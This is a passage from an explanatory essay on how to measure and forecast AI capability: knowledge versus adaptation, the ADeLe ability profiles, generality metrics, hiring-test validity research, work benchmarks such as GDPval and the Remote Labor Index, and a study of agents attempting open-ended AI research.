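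This solves one problem by introducing another arbitrary choice. At *p* = 0 the formula becomes the geometric mean, which is zero if any ability is zero. Fourati therefore replaces each zero with a tiny positive number, which gives GPT-5 a score of 16%. If he had used 1% of the full score instead, GPT-5 would have got almost 40%. He also points out that GPT-5's ARC-AGI-2 scores, about 10% and 18% in two configurations, are closer to its 24% than to 58%. But ARC-AGI-2 measures something different on a different scale, so the closeness may be a coincidence.

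How much one ability can make up for a lack of another also depends on the task. An agent that reads well can use a manual to make up for knowing little about a program, but reading skill can't make up for being unable to see the screen. A fixed formula for combining the scores into a total can't be right in both cases.

### Rating the tasks as well as the models

In *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) rate what each task demands instead of giving a single total score. *Nature* published a version of the study in 2026, according to AlphaGalileo's *ADeLe predicts the success of AI*.

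The researchers wrote 18 scales that run from 0, for no demand, to 5 or more. Eleven cover abilities such as logical reasoning, attention and understanding other minds. Five cover knowledge of the natural, social, formal and applied sciences, and of everyday facts. Of the other two, volume reflects how long the task would take a competent person, and atypicality rates how unlikely the task is to have appeared in books, websites or tests. Atypicality is meant to account for memory of specific tests, but it is only a judgement about the task, and nobody searched the models' training data. A separate figure measures how hard the answer is to guess.

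OpenAI's GPT-4o applied the scales to 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks. Its ratings had an average correlation of 0.86 with the levels that five people agreed on for a sample of the questions.

To measure a model's ability on one scale, Zhou and colleagues use the questions that demand at least as much on that scale as on any other. They plot the share that the model answers correctly at each level and fit an S-shaped curve. The model's ability is the level at which it has a 50% chance of success, and its 18 abilities together form its profile. Llama-3.1-405B, a large open model from Meta, had an ability of 4.3 in natural-science knowledge and answered 62% of the relevant questions correctly. Repeating the hardest questions many times would lower that percentage to below 40%, but the model's ability would still be 4.3.

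The following example, with made-up abilities, shows how a profile predicts results. One task is a question about which moulds make stored grain poisonous. Suppose it demands level 4 in natural-science knowledge and no logical reasoning. The other is a logic puzzle about unnamed classes (all A are B, some B are C, and so on), which demands level 4 in logical reasoning and no knowledge. Let the chance of success be

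1 / (1 + e^(demand − ability))

| | Knowledge ability | Reasoning ability | Mould question | Logic puzzle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 5 | 3 | 73% | 27% |
| Model B | 3 | 5 | 27% | 73% |

On a test with equal numbers of each task, both models score 50%, so the total gives no reason to prefer either. On a test with nine knowledge questions for every puzzle, the profiles predict 68% for A and 32% for B. The profiles also suggest different remedies, since a page from a textbook would probably help B with the mould question but wouldn't help A with the puzzle.

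To estimate a model's chance of success on a new question, Zhou and colleagues train a small program on the model's past results and the ratings of those past questions. They report that on tasks and benchmarks left out of the training, the program did better than predictors that work from the text of the question, including a fine-tuned language model.

The program had a smaller advantage on questions like those it was trained on. It predicted which questions the model would get right about as well as the best of the other predictors, but its probabilities were considerably better calibrated. When forecasts are well calibrated, the model correctly answers about 70% of the questions that were given a 70% chance. Such probabilities help a firm decide when a person should check an agent's work, but they don't show exactly where the agent will fail.

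Even the tasks and benchmarks left out of the training were similar to the rest. All were text questions from academic benchmarks. Few required much spatial reasoning or social understanding, and none required the 15 models to act over thousands of steps. The study therefore doesn't establish that a profile can predict whether an agent will keep a vending machine stocked for a year.

### Whether the two abilities separate in models

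Cattell's distinction rests on evidence about people, and a language model's abilities might not divide in the same way. Researchers use factor analysis to look for a small number of underlying abilities that would explain why some test scores rise and fall together. In *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, Kearns (2025) fitted factor models to results from the OpenLLM Leaderboard. The largest factor appeared to reflect the size of the language model.

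Scores in history and logic can correlate across language models because larger models do better at both, just as shoe size and vocabulary correlate among schoolchildren because both grow with age. A researcher who overlooked this could mistake a correlation that mostly reflects the number of parameters for evidence of general intelligence.

Kearns therefore built a statistical model in which an AI system's size influences its abilities, and its abilities influence its scores, with an allowance for measurement error. The model fitted the data better than ordinary factor analysis and predicted results on left-out benchmarks better than a method based on scaling laws, which relate performance to size. Accounting for size removes one obstacle to separating knowledge from reasoning, but it doesn't prove that the remaining abilities divide into those two categories.

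Zhou and colleagues provide fairly good and more direct evidence that knowledge and reasoning scores measure at least partly different things. They found that a model's knowledge scores depended mostly on its size, while scores for logical and quantitative reasoning rose in models that reason step by step before answering, such as OpenAI's o1. If the scores measured the same ability, size and step-by-step reasoning should affect both similarly. The study can't attribute every difference to these two factors, because it covered only three model families and the models differed in other ways too.

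### Generality without intelligence

Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025), in *On the Measure of a Model*, think that looking for abilities beneath the scores is a mistake. In their view, nobody has a stable definition of intelligence, and evaluation doesn't need one. It should measure generality, which they define as a model's expected performance over a distribution of tasks:

E(M) = sum over tasks of [*q*(*t*) × *f*(*t*)]

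Here *q*(*t*) is the share of task *t* in the distribution, and *f*(*t*) is model *M*'s score on it, from 0 to 1. The original formula is an expectation, which also covers infinitely many tasks. Prior knowledge counts fully, because the model's scores are the only information about it in the formula.

The result then depends on *q*. In the earlier example of two agents, *q* was the share of work in documented domains, and changing it reversed the ranking. Dhar and colleagues ask for a "diverse and representative sample of tasks", but they don't say whose tasks it should represent. A firm can use its own workload, but a public benchmark has no such obvious choice. If its designers copy the requests people send to AI systems today, they will include few tasks that people have stopped asking for because the systems fail at them. If they copy the whole economy, most tasks will involve handling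 physical objects, which a language model can't do.

Dhar and colleagues also prove that testing on *n* tasks instead of one reduces the error of the estimate by a factor of about √*n*. The proof assumes that the evaluator draws the tasks independently from the right distribution. Adding tasks from the wrong distribution makes the estimate more precise but doesn't correct the error caused by using that distribution.

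They acknowledge that an average isn't enough, because two models with equal averages can fail on very different tasks. They therefore arrange tasks by difficulty and measure how widely a model's successes spread along that scale. They then give a second definition of generality, as 1 divided by the spread. By this formula, a model that solves every task up to difficulty 1 and none beyond is about 32 times as general as one that solves every task up to difficulty 10, even though the second can do everything the first can and much more. The formula measures how orderly a model's failures are, so it can only supplement the average.

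Dhar and colleagues compare models' ARC-AGI scores with their rankings on LMArena, a website where visitors see two models' answers and vote for the better one. Models that score higher on ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2 don't necessarily rank higher on LMArena. The ARC results also don't match those on three practical tests: answering school science questions, extracting names from text, and programming. They conclude from this that intelligence benchmarks predict general competence poorly.

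This is a good reason not to choose a chatbot by its ARC score, but much weaker evidence that adaptation is useless for prediction. The comparisons are charts without a correlation coefficient, and even a coefficient would be uncertain with so few models. With ten models, for example, an observed correlation of 0.3 would be compatible with a true value from about −0.4 to 0.8. Scores on ARC-AGI-2 were also low in 2025. When several models score close to zero, chance can decide their order, and the correlation with anything else will be weak.

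Adaptation is also unlikely to show up on LMArena. Visitors mostly judge single answers or short conversations, and they may prefer a clear or friendly answer to a slightly more accurate one. A model that could learn an unfamiliar company's procedures over a month would have no chance to demonstrate it. Researchers would have to compare ARC scores with results on unfamiliar work to find out whether adaptation predicts anything.

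Dhar and colleagues add that an underlying ability explains nothing that the scores don't already show. The demand ratings are evidence against this. An average over past tasks gives the same forecast for every new task, regardless of difficulty. Zhou and colleagues found that average accuracy gave well-calibrated forecasts only for questions like those used to calculate it, whereas ability profiles carried over better to new benchmarks. This result doesn't depend on intelligence being a single thing.

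### Tasks that need both

Separate scores work best for tasks that depend mainly on one ability, but many tasks depend on several. Problems in AIME, a school mathematics competition, usually require both known theorems and a new way of combining them. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2025) nevertheless classify AIME as a test of crystallized intelligence and ARC-AGI as a test of fluid intelligence in *Truly Assessing Fluid Intelligence of Large Language Models through Dynamic Reasoning Evaluation*. Hendrycks and colleagues say that advanced mathematics draws on both their mathematics and their reasoning categories, so a failure there could lower either score.

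Yang and colleagues' own test of fluid intelligence has the same problem. Its grid puzzles have four levels of difficulty, and the hardest ones use gravity, reflection and thermal expansion. The models they tested did badly at that level, but a model could fail a gravity puzzle either because it didn't infer the rule or because it didn't connect the moving squares with what it knew about gravity.

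The amount of reasoning a task demands also depends on what the solver knows. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) describes demand ratings as the requirements that a fully competent solver must meet, but competent solvers can use different approaches. Someone who knows the formula *n*(*n* + 1)/2 can add the numbers from 1 to 100 with one multiplication and one division, while someone who doesn't must notice the pattern or do 99 additions. On a larger scale, GPT-5.4's knowledge of Python made most of a very difficult set of Brainfuck problems manageable. A rater has to assume one approach, and the rating will be wrong for an agent that uses another.

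Nor does a high knowledge score rule out a knowing–doing gap like the one with rotten food in *NetHack*.

An experiment could measure how knowledge and reasoning combine by varying both on the same tasks. Suppose an agent has to configure unfamiliar software, with or without the manual, and with a small or large allowance for reasoning. The success rates are made up:

| | Little reasoning | More reasoning |
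|---|---|---|
| Without the manual | 20% | 30% |
| With the manual | 30% | 80% |

Together, the manual and the extra reasoning add 60 points. The manual adds 10 points if the agent reasons little and 50 if it reasons more. Likewise, the extra reasoning adds 10 points without the manual and 50 with it. There is no single correct way to divide the 60 points between knowledge and reasoning, because most of the gain comes from having both. A firm deciding whether to write a manual for its agent would need to know the manual's gain at the level of reasoning it is willing to pay for.

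## Which construct forecasts autonomous AI

Autonomous AI carries out long jobs without human intervention. Anyone forecasting it can look at deployable competence, which includes what an agent learned about a field in training, or at adaptation, which excludes that knowledge. Employers face a similar choice between hiring people for what they already know and hiring them for how well they learn. Psychologists have studied that choice for about a century, and they have found more support for knowledge than one might expect.

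### What predicts how well people do a job

Psychologists judge a hiring test by its validity, the correlation between people's scores and their performance at work, usually as rated by a supervisor. In *The Validity and Utility of Selection Methods in Personnel Psychology*, Schmidt and Hunter (1998) combined 85 years of research on 19 hiring methods. Among these, job-knowledge tests, work samples (in which the applicant does a piece of the job) and tests of general mental ability each had a validity of about 0.5.

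Sackett, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting meta-analytic estimates of validity in personnel selection*, recalculated the figures and found most of them too high.

| Hiring method | 1998 estimate | 2022 estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Structured interview | 0.51 | 0.42 |
| Job-knowledge test | 0.48 | 0.40 |
| Work sample | 0.54 | 0.33 |
| General mental ability | 0.51 | 0.31 |
| Years of job experience | 0.18 | 0.07 |

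The dispute is about a statistical correction. When a firm hires only high scorers, its employees all have similar scores, so the test looks less predictive among them than it would among all applicants. Researchers correct for this by raising the correlation. If applicants' scores spread one and a half times as widely as employees' scores, an observed correlation of 0.25 becomes about 0.36. But about 80% of the studies in *Revisiting the design of selection systems in light of new findings* (Sackett, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) had tested people already in the job, whom firms had almost never hired on the basis of the test in question. Hiring had therefore barely narrowed the range of their scores, but earlier researchers had still applied a large correction.

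Some psychologists reject the revision because it leaves many studies uncorrected and doesn't account for job complexity. Newer data have lowered the estimate for general ability further, to 0.23. These estimates are also averages, and results vary a lot between workplaces. Still, Sackett and colleagues conclude that methods tied to a particular job tend to do better than measures of general traits.

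Job-knowledge tests and work samples only suit applicants who have had a chance to learn the job, so this evidence doesn't clearly favor knowledge. For beginners, Schmidt and Hunter recommend testing general ability, which they also found to be the best predictor of how well people learn. Years in a job had almost no correlation (0.01) with success in training for new skills.

Hunter (1986), in *Cognitive Ability, Cognitive Aptitudes, Job Knowledge, and Job Performance*, found that in civilian jobs ability correlated with job knowledge at 0.80, and job knowledge with performance at 0.80. If ability improved performance only through knowledge, it would correlate with performance at 0.80 × 0.80 = 0.64. Ability also has a direct effect, but according to Schmidt and Hunter it is only about 20% as large as the effect through knowledge in ordinary jobs, and about 50% as large in supervisory ones.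 These figures may be too high because they predate the revision. The general picture is that clever people do well at work mostly because they learn the job faster and end up knowing more about it.

*The Impact of Job Knowledge in the Cognitive Ability-Performance Relationship* supports the same conclusion with an experiment on 200 students. They took an ability test and a job-knowledge test, then dispatched trucks in a computer simulation. Knowledge predicted their results better than ability did, and accounted for much of ability's effect.

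Knowing a lot at the start is still different from learning quickly. Among 3,428 Air Force officers training as pilots, prior knowledge of flying helped in the early check flights but had almost no influence on how much the officers later learned, whereas ability did. An employer hiring for next week's flight would have reason to use a different test from one hiring for a ten-year career.

### Why the human evidence may not carry over

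Hunter's account has two links: ability produces knowledge, and knowledge produces performance. Both may be weaker in language models.

Chollet's argument already casts doubt on the first link, since a model's knowledge is mainly evidence of what its developer trained it on. To see how much this matters, suppose that a knowledge score is the sum of learning ability and exposure to the subject, and that the two are unrelated. The correlation between the knowledge score and learning ability is then

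1 / √(1 + (*s*ₑ / *s*ₐ)²)

where *s*ₑ is the spread in exposure and *s*ₐ the spread in ability. If exposure varies half as much as ability, as it might among applicants who have had similar chances to learn a job, the correlation is 0.89. If exposure varies twice as much, as it might among models from different companies, the correlation is 0.45. These spreads are invented, and in reality large models tend both to know more and to reason better, which would raise the correlation again.

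Models can fail to act on what they know (the knowing–doing gap), which makes their knowledge a less reliable predictor of their performance. A person who passes a test on safe food storage has usually handled food, but a model may have learned the rule without ever having to apply it.

Qin, Xi and colleagues (2025), in *APTBench*, found that common tests of models poorly predict how well they work as agents. They recorded how base models, which haven't yet been trained to follow instructions, scored on academic knowledge, school maths and short programming problems. They then compared these scores with how well the finished versions repaired software in SWE-bench Verified. All three correlations were weak. Six models scored between 86 and 88 on MMLU, the knowledge test, but differed by 30 points on the repairs.

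Restricted range, which was also a problem in the hiring research, may be part of the explanation. When six models score within two points of one another, their scores can't predict much about how they will differ, even if every repair depends on the knowledge the test measures. The result shows that MMLU no longer separates good models from one another, but an agent may still need the knowledge it tests.

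Qin and colleagues built a better predictor by turning records of successful work into nearly 6,000 questions that a base model can answer. One kind of question gives the fault and the first steps of a repair, and asks which plan should come next. Another gives a project's folder structure and asks for the right order of installation steps. Scores on these questions correlated strongly with results on SWE-bench Verified. Some of the questions come from SWE-bench Lite, which draws on the same collection of bug reports, so overlap may explain part of the correlation. But scores on the web research questions, which have no such overlap, also correlated strongly.

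APTBench resembles a work sample in hiring, while MMLU is closer to a written exam. On APTBench's software questions, Qwen3-4B averaged 38.8, while SmolLM3-3B, a model of similar size and design, averaged 24.3. Qin and colleagues think the gap comes mainly from whether developers trained the model on material suited to agents. This is an inference, because they didn't vary the training data while holding everything else fixed. If it is right, forecasting agent performance in a field depends heavily on whether developers will train for that field.

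### Paid work, with the context supplied

Tests built from paid work are the closest AI equivalent to the work samples that employers use. One is GDPval, a test with privately written tasks that OpenAI recommended over SWE-bench Verified. Its 1,320 tasks cover 44 occupations, from nursing to property management. Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) report that professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote the tasks, and that each takes an expert about seven hours. Other experts compared a model's work with a professional's without being told which was which.

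The best model at the time, Claude Opus 4.1, matched or beat the professional on 47.6% of the tasks in the public portion. The scores of OpenAI's models had been rising roughly linearly, so current models almost certainly score higher than this 2025 figure.

GDPval supplies far more context than most jobs do. Its instructions contain everything the agent needs to know about the task, and tasks in the public portion come with as many as 17 reference files. GDPval leaves out tasks that depend on extensive unwritten knowledge, a company's own software or talking to other people. In an experiment that gave the models less context, they performed worse.

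*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) uses longer jobs, taken from real freelance projects in fields such as architecture, video animation and data analysis. The 240 projects represent over 6,000 hours of work, or about 25 hours each, according to Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index* page. The score is the automation rate, which The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* defines as the share of projects on which human evaluators rate the AI's work at least as highly as the freelancer's.

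The best agent scored 2.5% when the index appeared in October 2025. In July 2026, the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reported 6.3% for GPT-5.5, 8.3% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 15.8% for Claude Fable 5. Import AI (2026) and The Decoder reported 16.1% for Fable 5, a difference of about one project. The newer models had a better harness, which may explain part of the rise.

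In late 2025, the best model nearly matched professionals on GDPval, while the best agent failed 97.5% of the freelance projects. Epoch AI describes the freelance projects as self-contained, like GDPval's tasks, so missing context is unlikely to explain the gap. The freelance projects are more than three times as long on average, and many involve 3D models or video, which are harder for a language model to produce and check than a report. The gap therefore doesn't measure how well agents learn on the job, which neither test was designed to measure.

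Brand and Burnham (2026) reach a similar view in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, written for Epoch AI. They expect progress on such tests to go along with real usefulness, but argue that even high scores wouldn't imply that AI can take over whole professions, because the tasks are well defined and relatively self-contained.

Newer models do fairly well on long professional tasks whose results a program can check. Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam v1.1* covers 122 public tasks from 55 sub-industries. Gemini 4 Carbon passed 45.9% of them, Claude Opus 5.5 and Kimi 3.1 Pro each passed 43.4%, and GPT-6 Astra passed 42.6%. The highest and lowest of these scores differ by only four tasks, so the order means little. Because the tasks are public, developers could train on similar ones, and the scores would then forecast performance on this type of work better than on other work.

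### The dispute over learning on the job

Dwarkesh Patel, who interviews AI researchers on his podcast, argued in 2025 that the main obstacle to replacing office workers is that models don't learn on the job. A new employee may not be very useful for months, but improves by picking up context and working out what went wrong. Patel compared using a language model to teaching the saxophone by sending each student away at the first mistake and giving the next one a page of notes, which wouldn't teach anyone to play however good the notes were.

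Later that year, Patel noted that AI companies were paying large sums to train models in particular skills, such as using a web browser or a spreadsheet. He reasoned that this would be a waste of money if models were about to learn such skills for themselves.

Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, thinks models remember too much. In an October 2025 interview with Patel, he said he would like to remove much of their memorized knowledge and keep a "cognitive core" that can reason and look up facts when needed. This would not by itself address Patel's complaint that models don't learn on the job, because the core could still lack lasting memory. A model could also learn on the job and keep all its memorized knowledge.

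The earlier cases offer some support for Karpathy. When GPT-5.5 mistook an unfamiliar ARC-AGI-3 game for *Breakout* or *Frogger*, it might have done better with less knowledge of old video games. But knowledge gives an agent ideas as well as facts, and looking things up only helps when the agent knows what to look for. GPT-5.4 solved almost every Brainfuck problem by writing Python programs to generate the answer. A core that had to look up Python first would probably have been much slower, and might not have thought of the method.

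Others expect broader training to remove the problem. Matthew Barnett, Tamay Besiroglu and Ege Erdil, who founded Mechanize, a company that builds practice environments for AI, argued in 2025 that training on thousands of varied tasks would make models good at picking up new ones, as training on huge amounts of text had done for language. When Patel pressed Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on the subject in February 2026, he said that the purpose of training on many tasks is to get models to generalize, not to cover every skill, and that their inability to learn on the job might turn out not to be a barrier. All four have a commercial interest in this view being true, though that doesn't make it false.

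Training might improve agents in either of two ways, which lead to different forecasts. It might cover one field of the economy after another until little work is unfamiliar. Agents would then improve in the fields they are trained in and stay much the same elsewhere, and progress would depend on how fast developers can build practice tasks. Or training in many fields might produce a general skill at handling new ones, in which case scores should also rise in fields where agents have had no training.

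The evidence so far is mixed. In the study of esoteric programming languages, agents of similar programming ability performed very differently, which shows that skill in Python doesn't automatically carry over. Yet the strongest agents did very well in languages with little training text, which is hard to explain by training coverage alone. In a cleaner test, developers would choose a few occupations at random, exclude all practice tasks for them from training, and check whether performance in those occupations improves along with performance in the others. No developer seems to have published such a test.

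However much developers spend on practice tasks, coverage can't extend to local context, such as the history of one firm's payroll system.

### A job with 100 steps

An invented example shows why people on both sides of this dispute could turn out to be right about autonomy. Suppose a job has 100 steps, and the agent must get all of them right. Ninety-five are familiar, and it succeeds at each with a probability of 99.9%. Five are unfamiliar, and there it succeeds 80% of the time. Its chance of finishing the job is

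0.999⁹⁵ × 0.80⁵ = 0.909 × 0.328 ≈ 30%

Developers or the employer could make some of the unfamiliar steps familiar, or the agent could become better at handling unfamiliar steps.

| Change | Chance of finishing |
|---|---|
| None | 30% |
| Familiar steps become perfect | 33% |
| Only one step is still unfamiliar | 72% |
| Success on all five unfamiliar steps rises to 95% | 70% |
| One unfamiliar step, with 95% success | 86% |

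Perfecting the familiar steps adds only three points to the agent's chance of finishing a job. The agent would already score close to 100% on a benchmark of familiar steps, and that score would barely indicate that it fails most of its jobs. Either of the other changes more than doubles its chance of finishing. Someone who sees only the finished jobs couldn't tell whether the agent had learned to adapt or its developers had reduced its need to.

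The two changes stop being equivalent when the agent repeats the job. An agent with good coverage but no memory meets the same unfamiliar step every week and fails it one time in five, while an agent that learns from experience may find the step unfamiliar only once. Coverage also has to be added before the job starts, so somebody must know in advance which steps will be unfamiliar.

The chance of success falls as the work gets longer. With ten such jobs in a row and no room for error, the agent with one unfamiliar step per job would finish all ten only about 4% of the time, and the agent with 95% success on five such steps about 3%. An agent with both improvements would finish all ten 22% of the time. People complete long projects despite frequent mistakes because they notice and fix them. Suppose the original agent notices half of its failures on unfamiliar steps and gets one more try at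 each. Its success on those steps rises from 80% to 0.80 + 0.20 × 0.5 × 0.80 = 88%, and its chance of finishing the 100-step job rises from 30% to 48%, without any new knowledge. A test that stops at the first error wouldn't measure this ability to recover.

The example treats steps as independent and equally important, but real steps aren't. A wrong early guess about what the client wants can make all the later steps useless, however well the agent carries them out.

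### Different forecasts need different tests

Deployable competence should forecast best for routine office work. The same kinds of invoice or complaint come up repeatedly, so a firm can write down its local rules once and give them to the agent every time. In the 100-step example, this is how the employer reduces five unfamiliar steps to one. Once the rules are written, GDPval's practice of supplying all the context is fairly realistic. A forecaster should still ask how long the writing takes, because a firm won't spend a week explaining a task that takes an hour a month. A useful addition to GDPval would be a test that gives agents only what a new employee gets on the first day, lets them ask questions, and records how much help they need by the twentieth task.

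Running a firm is different because nobody can give the agent all the context in advance. Suppliers and competitors change what they do, partly in response to the agent, and customers may try to talk it into losing money, as Project Vend showed. The human evidence may be a useful hint here, because ability, apart from what it contributed to knowledge, mattered more in supervisory jobs than in ordinary ones. A forecaster should therefore give more weight to adaptation and to results over months in which conditions change. High scores on single business tasks would be weaker evidence, since an agent could write an excellent marketing plan and a sensible budget yet fail to notice that the two no longer fit together.

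For cyber operations, most published capability scores come from puzzles and simulated networks where a program can check whether the agent succeeded. Developers can extend training more easily here than in most fields, because known software weaknesses are well documented and exact feedback makes practice easy. The resulting competence should forecast further progress on similar exercises quite well. It is less informative about real organisations, where systems and staff are local context and defenders may react. Testing agents on simulated networks unlike anything published would help show how well the skill transfers. Forecasting what attackers will achieve also requires accounting for access, safeguards and defence, which are not properties of the model.

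The most dramatic forecasts depend on whether AI can do open-ended research, because AI that could do AI research might speed up its own development. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tested this by giving agents the central question of an unpublished paper submitted to NeurIPS, a leading conference. The paper's own authors then reviewed the agent's paper as they would any other submission. No model could have memorized the findings, but everything it had learned about machine learning still counted toward its performance.

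They did this with two papers, one about the personas that language models adopt and the other about detecting when a model for tables of data is given data unlike the kind it was built for. Claude Opus 4.8 had six days for each, with $3,000 for running the model and further credit for GPUs. The authors gave the first agent's paper 2 out of 6 and the second's 1 out of 6, both clear rejections.

Lack of knowledge doesn't seem to have been the agents' main problem. Their surveys of earlier work impressed the authors, and their first hypotheses resembled the authors' own. The agents also did all the engineering, including running hundreds of experiments. When four rented machines kept crashing because of a missing folder, the agent found the cause and fixed it. Nine of eleven collaborators had predicted that the agents would get stuck on errors they couldn't resolve, so even people who work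 on AI research and policy had underestimated the agents' engineering ability.

The agents failed at deciding what to do next. One had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. The other tried a handful of signals from inside the model, found none that worked, and concluded that no such signal would, a conclusion one author called "a huge leap". Both gave up their most ambitious ideas within ten hours and never fundamentally changed course. They finished with more than half of their model budget unspent, although they could see how much was left.

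The agents also sent their drafts to AI reviewers, including a copy of the model that saw only the finished paper. That reviewer never recommended acceptance, and it raised many of the objections that the human authors later made. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims instead of redesigning the experiments. This looks like another knowing–doing gap, in which the model could identify a weak experiment as a reviewer but did not act on the criticism as a researcher. Kirgis and colleagues caution that both papers were bad, so a reviewer that rejected everything would have looked just as perceptive.

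Two papers are a very small sample. The human reviewers knew that an AI had written the work, and may have preferred their own approach to the question. A rerun of one paper with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's Codex harness produced similar failures, which makes it less likely that the first harness caused them. Stronger models have appeared since. Kirgis and colleagues disagree about whether the agents lacked creativity or judgement, or had fixed on an early idea.

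Neither a test of machine-learning knowledge nor METR's time horizon would have predicted the rejections, since the agents knew the field and could do the engineering. ARC-AGI-3 is more relevant in one respect, because a player must drop a wrong theory about the rules. But each game signals when a level is complete, whereas a researcher has to judge whether an answer is good enough. A more promising predictor would measure how often an agent changes its plan after evidence against it, and whether the new plan is better.

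How much this matters for forecasts of AI that speeds up its own development depends on how much of that development is open-ended, which Kirgis and colleagues say nobody knows. Agents have already beaten experts at some tasks with a fixed target, such as training a small language model faster. If most progress comes from improving numbers that a program can check, competence in documented engineering could produce much of it. But the two rejected papers are better evidence about the pace of progress than any engineering score if that progress depends on choosing which questions to ask and recognizing when an approach has failed.
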